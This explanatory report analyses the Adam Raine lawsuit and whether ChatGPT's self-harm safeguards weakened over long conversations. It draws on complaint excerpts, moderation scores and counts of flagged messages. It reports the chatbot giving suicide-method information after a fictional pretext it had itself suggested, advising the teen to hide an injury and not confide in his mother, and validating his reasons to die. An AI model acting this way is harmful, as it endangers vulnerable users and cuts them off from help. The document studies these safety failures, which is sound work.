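# How ChatGPT's Self-Harm Safeguards Weakened Over Long Conversations: The Adam Raine Case

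## The case and how ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards were meant to work

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. Over the seven months before his death, he used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, first for schoolwork and then as a confidant with whom he discussed wanting to die. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement conceding that parts of its model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Neither the lawsuit nor the company's statement settles whether the safeguards weakened with conversation length in this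 case or failed for some other reason.

### Adam Raine and the lawsuit

In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) described his son Adam as a voracious reader who loved basketball and Muay Thai. He said Adam was so well known for pranks that friends first thought the news of his death was another joke. Adam was thinking about a career in medicine. In *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, an article from The New York Times, his mother said his grades had improved and he was looking forward to returning to school for his junior year.

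The most detailed public account of how Adam Raine used ChatGPT comes from one side of the dispute, in the *First Amended Complaint*, the revised lawsuit filed by his parents' law firm, Edelson PC. According to the complaint, he became a regular user in September 2024, asking about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and the Hundred Years' War, and later about college admissions and California's rules for teenage drivers. Late that fall he began to write about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. In December he mentioned suicide. The complaint alleges that over the following months the chatbot discussed methods with him and continued the conversation after he had described several attempts. "You're my only friend, to be honest," he wrote to it one Saturday in March, according to transcripts that the family gave to Tuquero (2025), a reporter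 for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In these conversations ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

His parents knew nothing of this. About a week after his death, they got into his phone, expecting to find bullying in his text messages or trouble on social media. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, Raine told the senators.

Their suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the parents cannot yet identify. Most of the claims fall under product liability law and allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* reported that, besides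 damages, the parents want age verification, parental controls for minors and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

No trial has tested either account. In February 2026, a California Superior Court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the suit with eleven others and paused all twelve until a single trial judge could take them over. In August, that judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

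### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model such as GPT-4o is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The software treats the whole conversation as a single growing document, which contains the developer's standing instructions followed by every message and reply so far, in order. A turn is one user message and the reply to it.

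However long a conversation runs, it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the model's behavior changes during a conversation, the cause must be the accumulated text, the other software around the model, or chance, since each word is chosen partly at random. Over several months, the company may also have replaced the model with a new version under the same name, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that an update earlier that year made the model "too agreeable" and that the company withdrew the update.

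A model can use only a limited amount of text when it writes a reply. This limit, called the context window, was tens of thousands of words for models of GPT-4o's generation. Once a conversation exceeds it, the oldest messages drop out unless the software keeps a shortened version of them. Something a user disclosed early on may then have no influence on a much later reply.

Each new conversation starts a new document, but ChatGPT's saved memory feature keeps short notes about a user and adds them to the text of later conversations. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI turned this feature on by default, that Adam left it on, and that the notes included his age.

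"Length" can therefore mean a single conversation of several hundred turns, or months of separate conversations with only a few notes to connect them. Adam's use may well have been long in both senses, but a fault within one long conversation would not automatically lead to a fault across separate ones. OpenAI treats them as separate problems. In its August statement, it promised stronger safeguards within long conversations but said only that it was "researching ways" to make behavior consistent across several conversations.

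### The layers of protection

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had "a stack of layered safeguards" for users at risk. The first is safety training. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive, empathic language when a user writes about hurting themselves. This training makes the preferred replies much more probable than others, but it doesn't create an unbreakable rule, so some chance of a bad reply always remains.

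ChatGPT is also supposed to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help: in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis hotline, in Britain to the Samaritans, and elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. OpenAI lists referral as a separate safeguard but says the logic is "built into model behavior". Referral is therefore a product of training, like the previous safeguard, and whatever weakens one may weaken the other. Both take effect each time the model writes a reply, and both use everything in the context window as input. They are the only safeguards on OpenAI's list that could respond to the content of a whole conversation, and they are also the ones OpenAI's remark about degrading applies to.

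Moderation classifiers are separate programs that score a message or image for the probability that it contains harmful content. OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the safety training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. Edelson PC alleges that the company's moderation technology also scored every message and image that Adam sent. A classifier that scores one message at a time gives the same message the same score at any point in a conversation, so it cannot degrade as the conversation grows. But OpenAI admits that when content got through that it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the content's severity. Such a classifier can also miss an obvious warning spread across several messages that each look fairly mild. Edelson PC contends that OpenAI could analyze whole conversations for such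 patterns, but that its systems never stopped any of Adam's.

The last safeguard on the list is a pop-up reminder to take a break during very long sessions, with a button for users who want to keep chatting. It appears based on the length of the session, regardless of what the user has written. OpenAI introduced it on August 4, 2025, nearly four months after Adam's death.

When OpenAI detected a user who was planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, inform the police. OpenAI described no equivalent review for users who might harm themselves, and said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer those cases to law enforcement. Parental controls did not yet exist. Protection for a 16-year-old in the spring of 2025 therefore depended on the model's training and on classifiers that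 examined each message separately.

### Erosion, exposure and four other explanations

The degradation OpenAI describes can more precisely be called erosion, meaning that any given reply becomes more likely to break the safety rules as a conversation gets longer. It is easy to confuse with exposure, the greater chance of at least one bad reply simply because there are more replies. If every reply independently carries the same small risk *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of one in a thousand, the chance of a failure is 3 percent over 30 replies and 26 percent over 300, even though the model is equally safe throughout. Edelson PC puts Adam's use at a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April, so exposure must have grown a great deal, whether or not erosion occurred.

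Starting a new conversation should restore the safeguards if the problem is erosion, but it does nothing if the problem is exposure. In that case, only lowering the risk in each reply will help.

Erosion is also hard to recognize in records of real conversations, because the user can change as the conversation gets longer. A person whose distress deepens may ask more dangerous questions, and a model with constant but imperfect safeguards will fail more often on those. The safeguards have eroded only if the model's replies to comparable messages get worse as the conversation goes on.

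Four more explanations are in play. They are compatible with one another and with erosion, but each would leave a somewhat different trace.

| Explanation | What would have gone wrong | What to expect in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion with length | Each reply became likelier to break the safety rules as the conversation grew. | Refusals and referrals early on, and fewer of them later in reply to similar messages |
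| Exposure | The risk in each reply stayed the same, but there were a great many replies. | Bad replies from early to late, in proportion to the number of messages |
| Rules to stay in the conversation | OpenAI's instructions told the model to keep talking when a user raised suicide. | Sympathetic engagement from the first mention onward, and no attempt to end the exchange |
| Acceptance of a pretext | The model treated a dangerous request as harmless once the user offered a fictional or innocent reason. | A refusal, then the reason, then compliance within a turn or two, at any stage |
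| Sycophancy | The model agreed with the user and validated him when it should not have. | Agreement and flattery on all sorts of subjects, possibly stronger or weaker after an update |
| Detection without action | OpenAI's software registered the danger, and neither the software nor the staff acted on it. | High self-harm scores with no block, interruption or human contact afterward |

Each of the four explanations has some basis. Edelson PC alleges that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an older rule of outright refusal with an instruction to stay in the conversation. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* offers some support for this, reporting that a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that ChatGPT was deliberately trained not to cut off users who discussed suicide. OpenAI's admission about the overly agreeable update makes sycophancy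 a serious candidate, at least for the weeks when that version was in use.

The father's account supports more than one explanation. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators after the hearing, Matthew Raine (2025) stated that many conversations about suicide contained no referral or other safeguard. When ChatGPT did refuse, he wrote, it suggested a fictional purpose as a way around the refusal, and complied as soon as Adam adopted one. He added that "over time, those warnings stopped appearing altogether", and that he believed OpenAI's systems had been flagging the chats while the company did nothing. Only the disappearance of the warnings suggests that the safeguards weakened over time. The lack of safeguards in so many conversations fits better with a rule to keep talking, or with safeguards that were weak from the start, and the fictional workaround would look the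 same in a conversation of ten turns.

Telling these possibilities apart requires the good replies as well as the bad ones, with their dates and the messages that prompted them. Plaintiffs have no reason to include all of these in a complaint. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI has its own interest in the case, but this objection is fair, because a selection of the worst exchanges can establish that the safeguards failed, and roughly when, but reveals little about how often they worked. Even a complete transcript would not show how the same model would have answered Adam's last messages if they had been his first.

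## What the chat logs quoted in the lawsuit show

The fullest published record of Adam Raine's conversations is in the amended complaint filed by Edelson PC, which quotes or paraphrases about a dozen exchanges in date order, from late 2024 to the morning of his death. The exchanges do not neatly fit the pattern expected if the safeguards eroded, in which they would work near the start of the record and fail near the end.

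### December to mid-March

When Adam wrote in the late fall about feeling numb, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT did not suggest talking to a mental health professional. When he wrote that life seemed meaningless, it asked what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family. The New York Times wrote that these early replies offered "empathy, support and hope".

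The first mention of suicide in the complaint dates from December. Adam wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share, told him he was not alone, and remarked that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". The reply expressed concern but did not include a hotline or suggest telling anyone, and the "escape hatch" remark made the thought sound ordinary, even useful. ChatGPT is trained to refer people who express suicidal intent to help, and Adam had just denied any intent, so perhaps that safeguard did not yet apply. Even so, one would expect a referral in the complaint's earliest reply about suicide, before the safeguards had weakened.

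In January, ChatGPT began giving Adam information about suicide methods. Edelson PC quotes none of these exchanges but describes a pattern in which Adam asked, ChatGPT answered in detail, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources", and he asked for more. The New York Times reported that his father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, particularly after questions about methods. So ChatGPT was still referring Adam to help at least some of the time, but its training to withhold information was already failing.

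Adam also upgraded to a paid account that month. Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that she had tested five chatbots by asking for advice on suicide and self-harm. The free version of ChatGPT repeatedly declined and referred her to a helpline, but the paid version gave her harmful information. If Adam's upgrade made a similar difference, the change in January had nothing to do with the length of his conversations.

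On March 10, he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts about suicide. He then said that he had made preparations many times and stopped, and it told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". Neither quoted reply includes a referral, although a row of asterisks between them marks omitted text.

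Adam then began telling ChatGPT that he would kill himself that night. Edelson PC gives no exact dates for these messages but places them between March 10 and March 21. It says ChatGPT answered each one with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. These messages are among the plainest statements of intent in the complaint, and they came about three months after he first mentioned suicide. ChatGPT's replies, as his parents describe them, were better than those it gave in December.

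### The exchange of March 21

On March 21, Adam asked a general question about methods. ChatGPT answered at length and, according to Edelson PC, gave details he had not requested. It added that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", it could help him make the material accurate. If he was asking for personal reasons, it wrote, "I'm here for that too."

His next question was more specific, and this time ChatGPT resisted and provided crisis resources. Adam replied, "No, I'm building a character right now," and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave him detailed instructions.

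ChatGPT seems to have dropped its refusal because it accepted a pretext. Only one short message came between the refusal and the instructions, and it changed the stated purpose of the request, so the conversation's length can hardly account for the difference. The replies also did not get steadily worse, since ChatGPT answered the first question freely before it resisted the second.

ChatGPT had also given Adam the pretext that his requests were research for a story, as The New York Times likewise reported. By the time Adam mentioned a character, the model's input already contained an offer to help with one, which probably made compliance more likely. This effect of the earlier conversation requires only one reply, so it could occur just as easily in a conversation of three turns.

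The pretext doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's answers. Adam had not offered one when ChatGPT answered his first question, and the one he gave later was weak coming from someone who had recently said he was going to kill himself. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT had "the full history" of his suicidal thoughts and blames its acceptance of the excuse on OpenAI's written rules, which allegedly included an instruction to "assume best intentions". Erosion could also have contributed, if months of intimate conversation lowered the standard that an excuse had to meet. But it is unclear whether Adam's earlier messages were in the same conversation. If he had started a new one that day, ChatGPT may have had little more than its saved notes about him, and the story about a character would have seemed more plausible.

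An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the same model the same question and excuse in a new conversation and after a long series of disclosures. Each test would be repeated many times because replies vary. If the model complied equally often in both, conversation length would be irrelevant to this failure.

Outside researchers also found safeguard failures in shorter tests. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers, and PBS reported that ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behavior and then gave them detailed plans for it. The group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. A study by the research organization RAND found ChatGPT and two rival chatbots inconsistent on questions that were less extreme than direct requests for instructions but could still lead to harm, according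 to Fortune (2025). None of these tests followed months of personal conversation. Since ChatGPT evidently gave warnings and then complied with strangers too, the events of March 21 could have happened without its safeguards weakening over time, though Adam's history with it may have made them more likely.

### From March 22 to April 11

Early the next morning, Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide. It comforted him, but also told him that the attempt was not weakness and explained technical aspects of what he had done. In the quoted lines, it did not urge him to contact anyone. The story about a character cannot explain this reply, because Adam was plainly describing his own attempt.

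On March 24, Adam told ChatGPT about another suicide attempt. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry and offered to stay with him. He then sent a photograph of a visible injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT advised him on how to cover it up. This went beyond a missing safeguard, because someone at home might have seen the injury and realized what was happening. When he wrote that he would kill himself one of these days, ChatGPT answered that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings.

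ChatGPT at first responded much better to another attempt on March 27. When Adam wrote that he felt fine, it warned him that he could still be in grave danger and, according to Edelson PC, suggested medical attention. A few hours later, it advised him against confiding in his mother.

On April 4, Raine sent photographs of his self-inflicted injuries, and ChatGPT gave him first-aid advice. When he told it to shut up and made light of the injuries, it changed the subject to his depression. It suggested medical attention again when he asked whether he should have the injuries checked. Dropping sound advice about a physical emergency because the user was annoyed resembles sycophancy more than ignorance of the danger.

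ChatGPT's quoted replies from April 6 include no attempt to protect Adam. When he described how he imagined his death, ChatGPT discussed the idea in aesthetic terms and complimented his thinking. The next day, it told him that his reasoning about when to die made "complete sense".

In the early hours of April 10, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. That night, it also helped him get alcohol without his parents' knowledge, so its failures extended beyond conversations about suicide.

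A few hours later, on April 11, he asked technical questions about his preparations and sent a photograph. ChatGPT answered, offered further help and added that it was there for him if he had a "non-technical reason" for asking. Adam then made his purpose clear. ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking, confirmed what he wanted to know and wrote approvingly of his reasons for wanting to die. In the same reply, the last he received, it asked him to talk before he did "anything final".

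### Discouraging him from telling his family

ChatGPT failed in a different way on March 27, when Adam described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. It told him that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about such pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". It offered to help him work out whom he might safely tell, or else to "keep it just here, just us".

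In these replies, ChatGPT steered Raine away from the person closest at hand, when the purpose of referral is to connect a person in danger with someone who can help. Adding a hotline number would not have fixed that. The replies contain no dangerous information, so a filter that looked for instructions would have let them through, and a firm refusal to discuss methods would not have prevented them.

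Length also matters because users confide more over time, which makes some replies possible even if the safety training stays as strong as it was on the first day. In March, after Adam had called ChatGPT his only friend, it told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had "seen it all". ChatGPT could hardly have written that to a stranger, because the reply drew on months of Adam's confidences.

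Sycophancy explains this reply better than it explains the technical ones. In the transcripts that the family gave to Tuquero, Adam had just written that his brother "isn't friends with me, he's friends with what I show him", and ChatGPT repeated that thought in a stronger form. Edelson PC instead introduces the reply by saying that Adam felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, which makes the disparagement of his brother look like ChatGPT's own idea. The advice about his mother may have arisen the same way, but the complaint only paraphrases what he had told ChatGPT about her.

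ChatGPT was also inconsistent about whether Adam should confide in other people. The New York Times reported that the chatbot repeatedly recommended that he tell someone how he was feeling, but deterred him at "key moments". Its advice may have depended heavily on what he had just written.

### How well each explanation fits

The best evidence that the safeguards weakened comes from comparing March with April. In March, ChatGPT suggested getting help each time Adam said he was about to kill himself, and it responded to a specific technical question with crisis resources until he gave an excuse for asking. On April 11, it answered his technical questions without an excuse and kept answering after he disclosed their purpose. If the quoted passages are representative, its replies to roughly similar messages got worse within three weeks. Matthew Raine also told senators, in written answers after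 the hearing, that the warnings eventually stopped appearing.

The early exchanges are evidence against the idea that the safeguards weakened over many turns. ChatGPT made no referral in December, was giving out information about methods in January, and answered the first question on March 21 without any excuse from Adam. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all, not even in a first exchange", and calls the idea of degradation a "distraction". A first exchange has no earlier text that could have weakened the safeguards, so if the allegation is true, many of the failures must have had another cause.

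This claim calls for some caution, however. Edelson PC gives no example, and "first exchange" could mean the first in a new conversation, the first about a particular method or the first about suicide. The firm also has a reason to prefer this account, because much of its case rests on the claim that OpenAI deliberately removed a rule against such conversations. Elsewhere in the complaint, it cites OpenAI's admission that its safeguards degraded as evidence that the product was defective. Lawyers may argue both, but the complaint is inconsistent on this point.

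Some safeguards also lasted longer than others. ChatGPT was still recommending medical attention on April 4, a week before Adam's death, but it had not reliably withheld information since January. On both March 21 and April 11, it answered a technical question and then added that it was there for him if he had a personal reason for asking. The recurrence of this response three weeks apart suggests that it was a stable feature of the model.

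That habit fits the alleged rule to stay in the conversation. Edelson PC argues that whenever Adam expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT acknowledged his emotion, reassured him and kept him talking, through its last reply. It does not try to end a conversation in any of the quoted exchanges. Matthew Raine (2025) described much the same behavior in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his Senate testimony: "cursory hotline resources but always continuing to help, engage, and validate". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline does not interrupt a harmful conversation if the chatbot then continues it. But a rule to keep talking does not explain the instructions or the advice about Adam's mother, because a model can stay in a conversation and still decline to give dangerous information.

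In its last replies, ChatGPT mentioned a date in August that Adam had previously given for his suicide. This is evidence against one simple explanation of how length contributed to the failure, that the conversations had grown so long that his earlier disclosures had dropped out of ChatGPT's context window. The date may even have done harm, if it made the danger seem months away.

A failure to recognize the danger is not a good explanation either, because ChatGPT had identified suicidal ideation on March 10 and wrote on the last night that it knew what Raine was asking. The risk scores from OpenAI's monitoring software are separate evidence about what the company's other systems detected.

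It is harder to judge whether longer use simply gave the safeguards more chances to fail. On March 27, ChatGPT gave sound medical advice and harmful replies within hours of each other, which is consistent with every reply carrying the same moderate risk. But a failure rate can't be estimated from a few dozen replies chosen by lawyers. In the quoted exchanges, the safeguards look unreliable from the beginning, for more than one reason, and they may have become worse in April.

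### The limits of excerpts

In the complaint, Edelson PC quotes many dangerous replies at length but paraphrases every referral to crisis help. The one on March 21 appears only as a bracketed note that ChatGPT "initially resists", so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT refused firmly or gave a hotline number followed by a partial answer. Yet figures from both sides suggest that protective replies were common. OpenAI counted more than 100, Bloomberg Law reported, while an analysis of account data from the family's attorneys found 74 warnings, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*.

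The quotations are also short. Tuquero found that ChatGPT's reply about Adam's brother ran to 384 words, of which the complaint quotes about 40. The rest might include advice to talk to his brother, or more text like the quoted part. Omissions can change how a reply reads, as with ChatGPT's last reply on April 11. In its account of that night, the complaint ends the quotation after ChatGPT sympathetically explains why Adam wanted to die. It doesn't quote ChatGPT's request that he talk first until about fifteen pages later, in an argument about OpenAI's rules. The request hardly redeems the reply, but anyone who read only the first excerpt would conclude that ChatGPT hadn't tried to delay him.

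The dates are not entirely certain either. Edelson PC places the exchange about Adam's parents' guilt five days before his death in one passage and on April 10, the day before his death, in another. This discrepancy matters because the argument that the safeguards weakened late depends on changes within about three weeks. A few days would not matter much in a trend over several months.

The complaint gives the dates of messages but not their positions within a conversation, which is a more important gap for a theory about length. ChatGPT stores chats separately, so a message sent in April might have been the third in a new conversation or the three-hundredth in an old one. The theory that safeguards weakened as conversations grew would gain a good deal of support if the worst replies came deep into very long conversations, and would lose most of its support if they were spread evenly across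 short and long ones. The full logs should contain this information.

Those logs are not public. The family declined to give The New York Times the whole transcript and later gave Tuquero portions of it. In a December 2025 update on the sealed transcripts, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only a select portion under seal and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to release.

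With the full logs, researchers could count ChatGPT's protective replies, compare its answers to similar messages and see where in each conversation the safeguards failed. They would still have only one case and no comparison, and Raine's messages became more serious over the months. His case is also known because he died and his parents found the chats. Long conversations in which the safeguards held do not lead to lawsuits, and neither do most short ones in which they failed.

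The excerpts show that ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to a teenager who had told it he was suicidal. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, acknowledged in a message to employees that some responses in the days before Raine's death showed where safeguards "did not work as intended", according to The New York Times. She did not say in the message whether the same safeguards would have worked in a shorter conversation.

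## What the message counts and monitoring scores show

Edelson PC quotes Adam's conversations and also gives totals for his whole account, including how often he and ChatGPT mentioned suicide and how many messages OpenAI's moderation software flagged. Unlike the excerpts, the totals cover ordinary exchanges as well as the worst ones. But they come from the same law firm, some are hard to reconcile, and most measure how dangerous the conversations became rather than how well ChatGPT responded.

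### How a score leads to an action

A moderation classifier learns from examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless. It scores each new message from 0 to 100 percent in several categories, which Edelson PC says include self-harm, violence and sexual content. A high self-harm score means the message closely resembles the labeled examples of self-harm content. The score measures the classifier's confidence rather than urgency, so a plain statement about an old injury may score higher than a vague message from someone in immediate danger.

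A score leads to action only if engineers set a threshold and program the software to respond when the score exceeds it. The software might block a reply, display a hotline number or alert a human reviewer, and each action can have its own threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also more harmless ones.

When the software fails to act on a dangerous message, either the classifier scored it too low, the company set the threshold too high, or the company attached no action to the threshold. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI mostly blamed low scores and said it was "tuning those thresholds". Adjusting thresholds can compensate for low scores, but it does not make the classifier better at distinguishing dangerous messages from harmless ones.

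The meaning of a high score also depends on who wrote the message. If a user writes that he wants to die, the message should score high, but blocking it would leave him without an answer. A high score on ChatGPT's reply is more damning, because OpenAI says its classifiers block harmful replies.

### The flagged messages

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 percent, including 23 above 90 percent. The rest scored 50 percent or less, so the threshold for a flag must have been fairly low. The firm says flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. By contrast, when Adam asked for an image of a public figure, ChatGPT refused and cited its content policy.

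The complaint does not break down the 377 messages into Adam's and ChatGPT's replies. If many were replies, a safeguard that OpenAI describes as automatic failed repeatedly. The lack of any block is less surprising if nearly all were Adam's, though one would still expect some other response.

It is also unclear how the family obtained the scores. Edelson PC says OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time, but the firm attributes at least one score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that outside developers can use to score material. If OpenAI's software recorded these scores while Adam was alive, the company had a warning and did not act on it. If someone ran the logs through the service after his death, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected.

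The weekly figures don't fit the total very well either. Two or three flags a week in December add up to about a dozen. Unless many came before December, the remaining 365 or so must have averaged about 25 a week from New Year's Day to April 11. If the weekly number started low in January, it must later have risen well above 25. The April figure of "over 20" may therefore be an understatement, or the flags may have peaked in March.

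Edelson PC also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. This comparison is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT's replies could be very long, and because the American hotline has "suicide" in its name, so a referral can add to ChatGPT's total. Subtracting even 200 such mentions, though, would leave more than a thousand. The count also doesn't separate replies that urged Adam to stay alive from replies that discussed how he might die.

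### Messages containing self-harm language

*Amended Complaint* (2025), a press summary by the family's lawyers, gives figures for three months. It counts "chats", which presumably means messages, because 300 separate conversations in about four hours a day would leave less than a minute for each. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, taking "a few dozen" as 36.

| Month in 2025 | Messages a day | Share with self-harm language | Implied number a day | Implied number a week |
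|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% | 0.6 | 4 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 | 154 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 | 357 |

The lawyers describe this as a tenfold increase. That is true of the share, which rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. The daily number rose from less than one to about 50, an increase of roughly 65 to 130 times, depending on what number "a few dozen" means.

Both changes matter in judging whether the safeguards eroded. Suppose that every message with self-harm language carried the same 5 percent risk of a harmful reply throughout. Adam would have received about one harmful reply in all of January and two or three a day in April. The logs would look as if the safeguards had collapsed, although the risk from any given message had not changed. Heavier use alone would not explain the rising share, so the conversations themselves must also have changed.

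However, the April figures do not match the number of flags. About 51 messages a day is 357 a week, some 17 times the "over 20" that the software supposedly flagged. At that rate, the first eleven days of April would have had about 560 messages with self-harm language, more than all the flags in the account's history. The two measures roughly agree in winter, with about four messages a week in January and two or three flags a week in December.

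One possible reason is that 300 was a peak, not an average. Edelson PC writes in one passage that Adam's use reached more than 300 chats per day by April, and in another that he sent over 300 messages "in a single day" in his final weeks. A third passage says he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages per day, which is compatible with the second figure if it includes ChatGPT's replies. But a lower average can't account for the whole gap. If 17 percent of Adam's messages came to 20 a week, he would have been sending only about 17 a day, fewer than in January. The same complaint says he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March, up from less than an hour in December.

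More likely, the two measures count different things. The lawyers may have searched the logs for particular words, while the classifier judged each message as a whole. Some messages with self-harm language would not deserve a flag, such as one in which Adam said he felt better. If both April figures are right, the classifier flagged only about 6 percent of the messages that contained such language. That would be a serious failure of detection, and it would be hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that OpenAI's systems documented the crisis as it unfolded. Neither the complaint nor the summary defines "self-harm language", and the public record does not show whether the two measures count the same thing.

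### Whether the hotline referrals continued

To test whether the safeguards weakened, one would compare the number of referrals each month with the number of messages that called for one, but only totals are public. Account data from the family's attorneys shows 74 suicide hotline warnings between December and April, according to Storyboard18, a news site summarizing a Washington Post report. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals, but its count is broader. It covers referrals to "crisis resources and trusted individuals", as Claims Journal (2025) reported, so advice to talk to a relative would qualify, and both counts may be correct.

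The attorneys supplied the data, so the lower count is not fully independent of the lawsuit. Still, they had little reason to exaggerate the number of warnings, and OpenAI claims there were even more. *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) also reports, from the same data, that ChatGPT mentioned one suicide method 243 times.

There were 74 alerts for 377 flags, or about one for every five. This ratio is rough because one alert may cover several messages, and some high-scoring messages do not need an alert.

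December had only about a dozen flags, so it can hardly account for most of the 74 alerts. Many must have come in January or later, when ChatGPT was already giving Adam information about methods. This agrees with the quoted exchanges, in which ChatGPT kept making referrals after it had stopped withholding dangerous information. If long conversations had weakened all of ChatGPT's safety training at once, one would expect it to stop doing both at about the same time.

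It is harder to say how long the referrals lasted. Adam's father told senators that the warnings eventually stopped, which a monthly count could confirm or refute. But even if some referrals continued into April, the safeguard could still have weakened. If the 74 referrals had been spread evenly over the 19 weeks from December 1 to April 11, there would have been about four a week. That is more than one per flagged message in December but fewer than one for every five in April, so a flagged message would have become less likely to receive a referral. If referrals had instead increased as fast as flags, this safeguard would not have weakened.

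### Why scoring each message separately misses a pattern

In March, after telling ChatGPT that he was going to kill himself, Adam wrote, "It's been a few hours, I wanna do it still." Anyone who had read the previous messages would recognize this as an emergency. But a classifier that receives only that sentence has no information about what "it" refers to, and someone thinking about quitting a job could write the same words.

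Other warning signs appear only across multiple messages. Edelson PC lists increasing isolation, farewells and explicit planning of a date among the signs in Adam's conversations. Software must compare messages over time to recognize that a person is withdrawing from friends or returning to the same subject more often each week. The software could also have used ChatGPT's saved memory, which according to the firm recorded Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". Either detail would make an ambiguous message more worrying.

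The firm contends that OpenAI could analyze whole conversations. It writes that this analysis "would have revealed" the warning signs if applied to Adam's conversations, which implies that OpenAI did not apply it to them. By October 2025, OpenAI was describing work on detecting "aggregate signs" of suicide risk, and it later extended detection across conversations.

According to the complaint, the photograph Adam sent on the last night, showing his preparations, scored 0 percent for self-harm, so no threshold would have caught it. Missing context explains part of this, since the account by then contained months of messages about suicide. It probably doesn't explain everything, because a person who saw only the photograph would have had reason to worry.

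ChatGPT, which had the surrounding conversation, correctly interpreted the same photograph and answered Adam's questions about it instead of refusing. The classifier, which could have blocked the exchange, did not detect the danger that ChatGPT identified. If the classifier scored the image alone, the length of the conversation cannot explain its error, but the length could still have contributed to ChatGPT's failure to refuse.

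### How many people a low threshold would flag

The number of people who use ChatGPT made it difficult for OpenAI to set its thresholds low enough to catch every user in Adam's position. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

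Suppose a classifier examines 800 million users a week, of whom 1.2 million show these signs and 798.8 million do not. The error rates below are hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of users with signs whom it flags | 95% | 60% |
| Share of other users whom it flags | 1% | 0.05% |
| Users rightly flagged | 1,140,000 | 720,000 |
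| Users wrongly flagged | 7,988,000 | 399,400 |
| Users with signs whom it misses | 60,000 | 480,000 |
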